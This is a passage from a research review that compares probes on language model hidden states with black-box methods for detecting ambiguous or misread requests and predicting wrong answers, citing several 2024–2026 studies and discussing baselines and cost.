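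Zhang and colleagues' ambiguity probes were at least about 90% accurate on AmbigQA, but they may have relied on the questions' length and wording. The two results therefore don't show whether probing works better than asking the model.

The black-box detector's mistakes show where another method is needed. On the image dataset where it scored highest, with Gemma 3 27B, it missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. In 69 of the missed cases, the model gave at most two different answers across all the edits, which suggests that it had sometimes settled on one object without saying so. An internal reading might show which object the model chose, but asking it "Which object do you mean?" might too, and neither would show which object the user meant.

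Chen and colleagues also fed some of the answers to edited versions of a question back to Qwen3 4B and had it answer the original question again. On AmbigQA, accuracy rose from 12% to 27% for ambiguous questions and from 16% to 34% for unambiguous ones. Resolving ambiguity can't explain the improvement on unambiguous questions, so it may not explain the improvement on ambiguous ones either.

### Predicting wrong answers

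Researchers have compared internal readings with outside methods more thoroughly for wrong answers than for misread requests. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics or programming problem, using activations from just before it started writing. They ran each problem up to 50 times to measure the model's success rate. They compared the probes with two baselines, problem length and a classifier based on word frequencies.

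When Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B gave one answer to each mathematics problem, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the word classifier and 0.61 for length. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 1.5B, length alone scored 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68.

Some of the competition problems had difficulty ratings based on students' results. The probes predicted these human ratings well, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. Longer reasoning made prediction harder. When GPT-OSS 20B moved from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% and the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so much of the information was still present but harder for a linear probe to read.

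Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each problem to a model likely to solve it, and matched the best single model on one dataset at up to 70% lower cost. But they didn't compare the probes with the models' own estimates of success, which would have required extra generation, so the study doesn't test premise 6.

The choice of baseline can decide such a comparison. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers over 50 questions. They scored each new answer $A$ to a question $Q$ by how far its activation pointed in that direction:

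$$s = \hat\delta \cdot \tilde h(Q, A),$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the direction and $\tilde h$ the activation, both rescaled to length 1. On multiple-choice science questions, choosing the highest-scoring answer gave Qwen2.5 1.5B an accuracy of 61.1%. Choosing the answer text to which the model gave the highest probability gave only 41.0%.

That baseline is weak because the model scores each answer without seeing the other options, and the probability of a text also depends on how common its wording is. Letting the model choose from a lettered list would be a fairer test of what it can report. Armstrong and colleagues found even larger gains, of 38 to 52 percentage points, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. But a scoring method might learn from 50 labelled examples what truthful answers in that dataset tend to sound like. A direction learned from the science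 questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, so the method was evidently not detecting correctness in general.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured the added value directly. They combined what an observer can get without activations: the prompt, the answer, token probabilities, agreement among samples and the model's stated confidence. Calling this combination $S^*$ and the hidden states $H$, they calculated

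$$\Delta_H = \mathrm{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \mathrm{AUROC}(S^*).$$

When Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had to recall identifiers for cybersecurity techniques and weaknesses, adding hidden states raised the AUROC for predicting errors by about 0.004 at most. This task left almost no room for improvement, because with Qwen the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98. The multiple-choice results are more informative, and they show modest gains of 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 once the baseline included the full text of its response.

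A model's activations sometimes contain more information than its written answers. According to *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The method didn't always need labelled examples of the statistic it was estimating, because it could learn from other statistics. But the language model learned these facts in training, and its interpretation of a single request may not be represented as strongly.

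### Controlling for difficulty

Hard questions produce more errors, so a probe can predict errors by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examined this in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin kept only answers in which the model had not stated a conclusion by then. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written.

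Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and added six facts about each one to the baseline, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. Most of the probe's apparent advantage disappeared, with the baseline scoring 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so it was detecting something besides difficulty. But a word-frequency classifier did the same in 75% of pairs, using the text of those 48 tokens. Both seemed to detect how early the conclusion appeared, since it usually came earlier in wrong answers. When several complete answers were available, adding the probe to a measure of their agreement did not measurably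 improve decisions about which answers to withhold.

The same design would suit misunderstood requests. Researchers could sample many answers to the question about Meta and compare the runs that give the company total with those that give the segment figure. Because every run has the same prompt, a probe couldn't tell them apart by the prompt's wording. For the same reason, the activations are identical until the model starts to write, so the comparison needs readings from after that point. An earlier reading can at most show that the model could give either answer.

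### From detecting an error to correcting it

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, paused Qwen3 models partway through mathematics problems and had them write a question to a teacher. A probe used the activations from before and after the question to predict whether the final answer would be right, without the teacher's reply. It worked best with both sets of activations. Writing the question apparently made the activations more informative, so prompting and probing can work together.

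The largest model's predictions had a Brier score of 0.121, where the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and 0 is perfect. That score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the models were usually right. For a model that is right 88.5% of the time, always predicting 88.5% would score about 0.10.

If the probe predicted trouble, the teacher replied and the model rewrote the step. Rewriting was as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3 14B solved 88.5% of competition-level problems on its own. With the teacher, it solved 87.8% or 89.1%, depending on when the software consulted the probe.

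In most of these tests the teacher was the same model with the same information, so its replies could add little. A user who wanted Meta's company total knows something the model doesn't, and could correct the misunderstanding in a single reply. The gap between detecting a mistake and correcting it may therefore be smaller for misread requests than for mathematical errors.

### Whether models know when they are following instructions

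Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, studied something closer to inferred tasks. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model's response would comply with a simple instruction. On tasks the probes hadn't seen, AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, but on new types of instruction the probes were close to chance. Moving the activations along the probe's direction made the models comply more often than random changes did, so the signal had some effect on behaviour.

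This signal probably doesn't represent understanding. Heo and colleagues found that it was more closely related to the prompt's phrasing than to the difficulty of the task or instruction. A model may handle some wordings better than others, and the probe may detect which sort of wording the model has received. Software could still use the probe to identify requests that need rewording, but the score wouldn't show what task the model had inferred.

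The instructions were also clear, so the failures were probably not misunderstandings. A model that uses a comma after being told to avoid commas most likely understood the instruction but failed to follow it. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025) found that existing ways of estimating uncertainty worked poorly when models made subtle errors in following instructions. Using the models' internal states helped somewhat but was still inadequate in more complex cases.

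Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, tested nine kinds of instruction, such as using a given number of words or writing a positive review. A single probe for all nine did worse than most of the specialised ones, which fits the failure of Heo and colleagues' probe on new types of instruction. But their timing results look quite different from Heo and colleagues', with probes near chance before the response began and 85% to 95% accurate during it. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor compliance as they write instead of planning for it.

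The early scores may be low simply because the data seem to pair prompts with prewritten responses, some of which follow the instruction and some of which don't. Activations from before the response can't indicate which kind comes next. The high scores during the response don't establish much either, because an ordinary program could count the words or search the text for the required one.

### Why predicting failure is not detecting misunderstanding

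A probe can be good at predicting failure and miss every misunderstanding. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 requests wrong, 150 because it lacks the skill and 50 because it misread them. Suppose also that a probe always scores the 150 above the requests that went well, but can't tell the 50 from them. Its AUROC is then

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875.$$

This would be a better result than nearly all of those above, even though the probe would be useless for catching misread requests. Failure labels group together wrong answers that have several different causes, so the score will mostly reflect the most common cause.

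*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to look for something other than correctness in a model's hidden states. In its tests, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less over features of the prompt. It argues that correctness is a relation between the answer and the world, and that a model need not represent this relation. But the model itself decides whether to refuse or make something up, so its activations must encode that decision somewhere.

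By that reasoning, the inferred task is a better target for internal readings than failure, because the output depends on which task the model has inferred. But whether that is the task the user intended again depends on something outside the model.

The two kinds of alarm also call for different responses. A stronger model may solve a problem that a weaker one couldn't, which is why Lugoloobi and colleagues' routing works. But a stronger model given the same question about Meta's operating income has no better evidence of which figure the user wants.

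### When an internal reading would be worth the cost

Li and colleagues' measure of added value could test premise 6 if its labels marked misread requests instead of wrong answers. The baseline should include the text of the request, the model's restatement, its verdict on whether the request is ambiguous, and the agreement among sampled answers. For the question about Meta, it should also include the probability of each income figure. A reading of the inferred task would add information if combining it with this baseline identified misread requests better than the baseline alone.

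A linear probe could also be worth having because it takes little computation to run. In a model with 8 billion parameters, processing one token takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations, and a linear probe on 4,096 numbers adds about 8,000. Generating ten sampled answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. A company that serves its own model could therefore run a probe on every request, and question the model directly or sample more answers only for the requests the probe flags. In that role the probe wouldn't need to beat the other methods, but it would have to catch most of the misunderstandings they would catch. Training it would still require labelled cases, and customers who reach a model only through its provider's interface usually can't read its activations.

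Internal readings could also help with agents that take actions, because software could take a reading before each risky step, when the activations already exist. Repeated sampling is harder to use here, since an agent can't delete a customer's files ten times to test whether its choices are consistent. It can sample ten plans, but plans are long, and its interpretation may change while it carries one out. If a reading raised an alarm, someone would have to be available to respond, or the agent would stop.

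The case for internal readings is clearest when a model's description of the task doesn't match what it does. Suppose the model restates the task as finding Meta's company total and then reports the segment figure. If an internal reading had indicated the segment before the answer began, it would have revealed a problem that the restatement didn't. Researchers could collect runs where this mismatch occurs and count how often the reading agreed with the answer instead of the restatement. They should also measure how common the mismatch is, because if restatements nearly always match the answers, asking the model will be enough.
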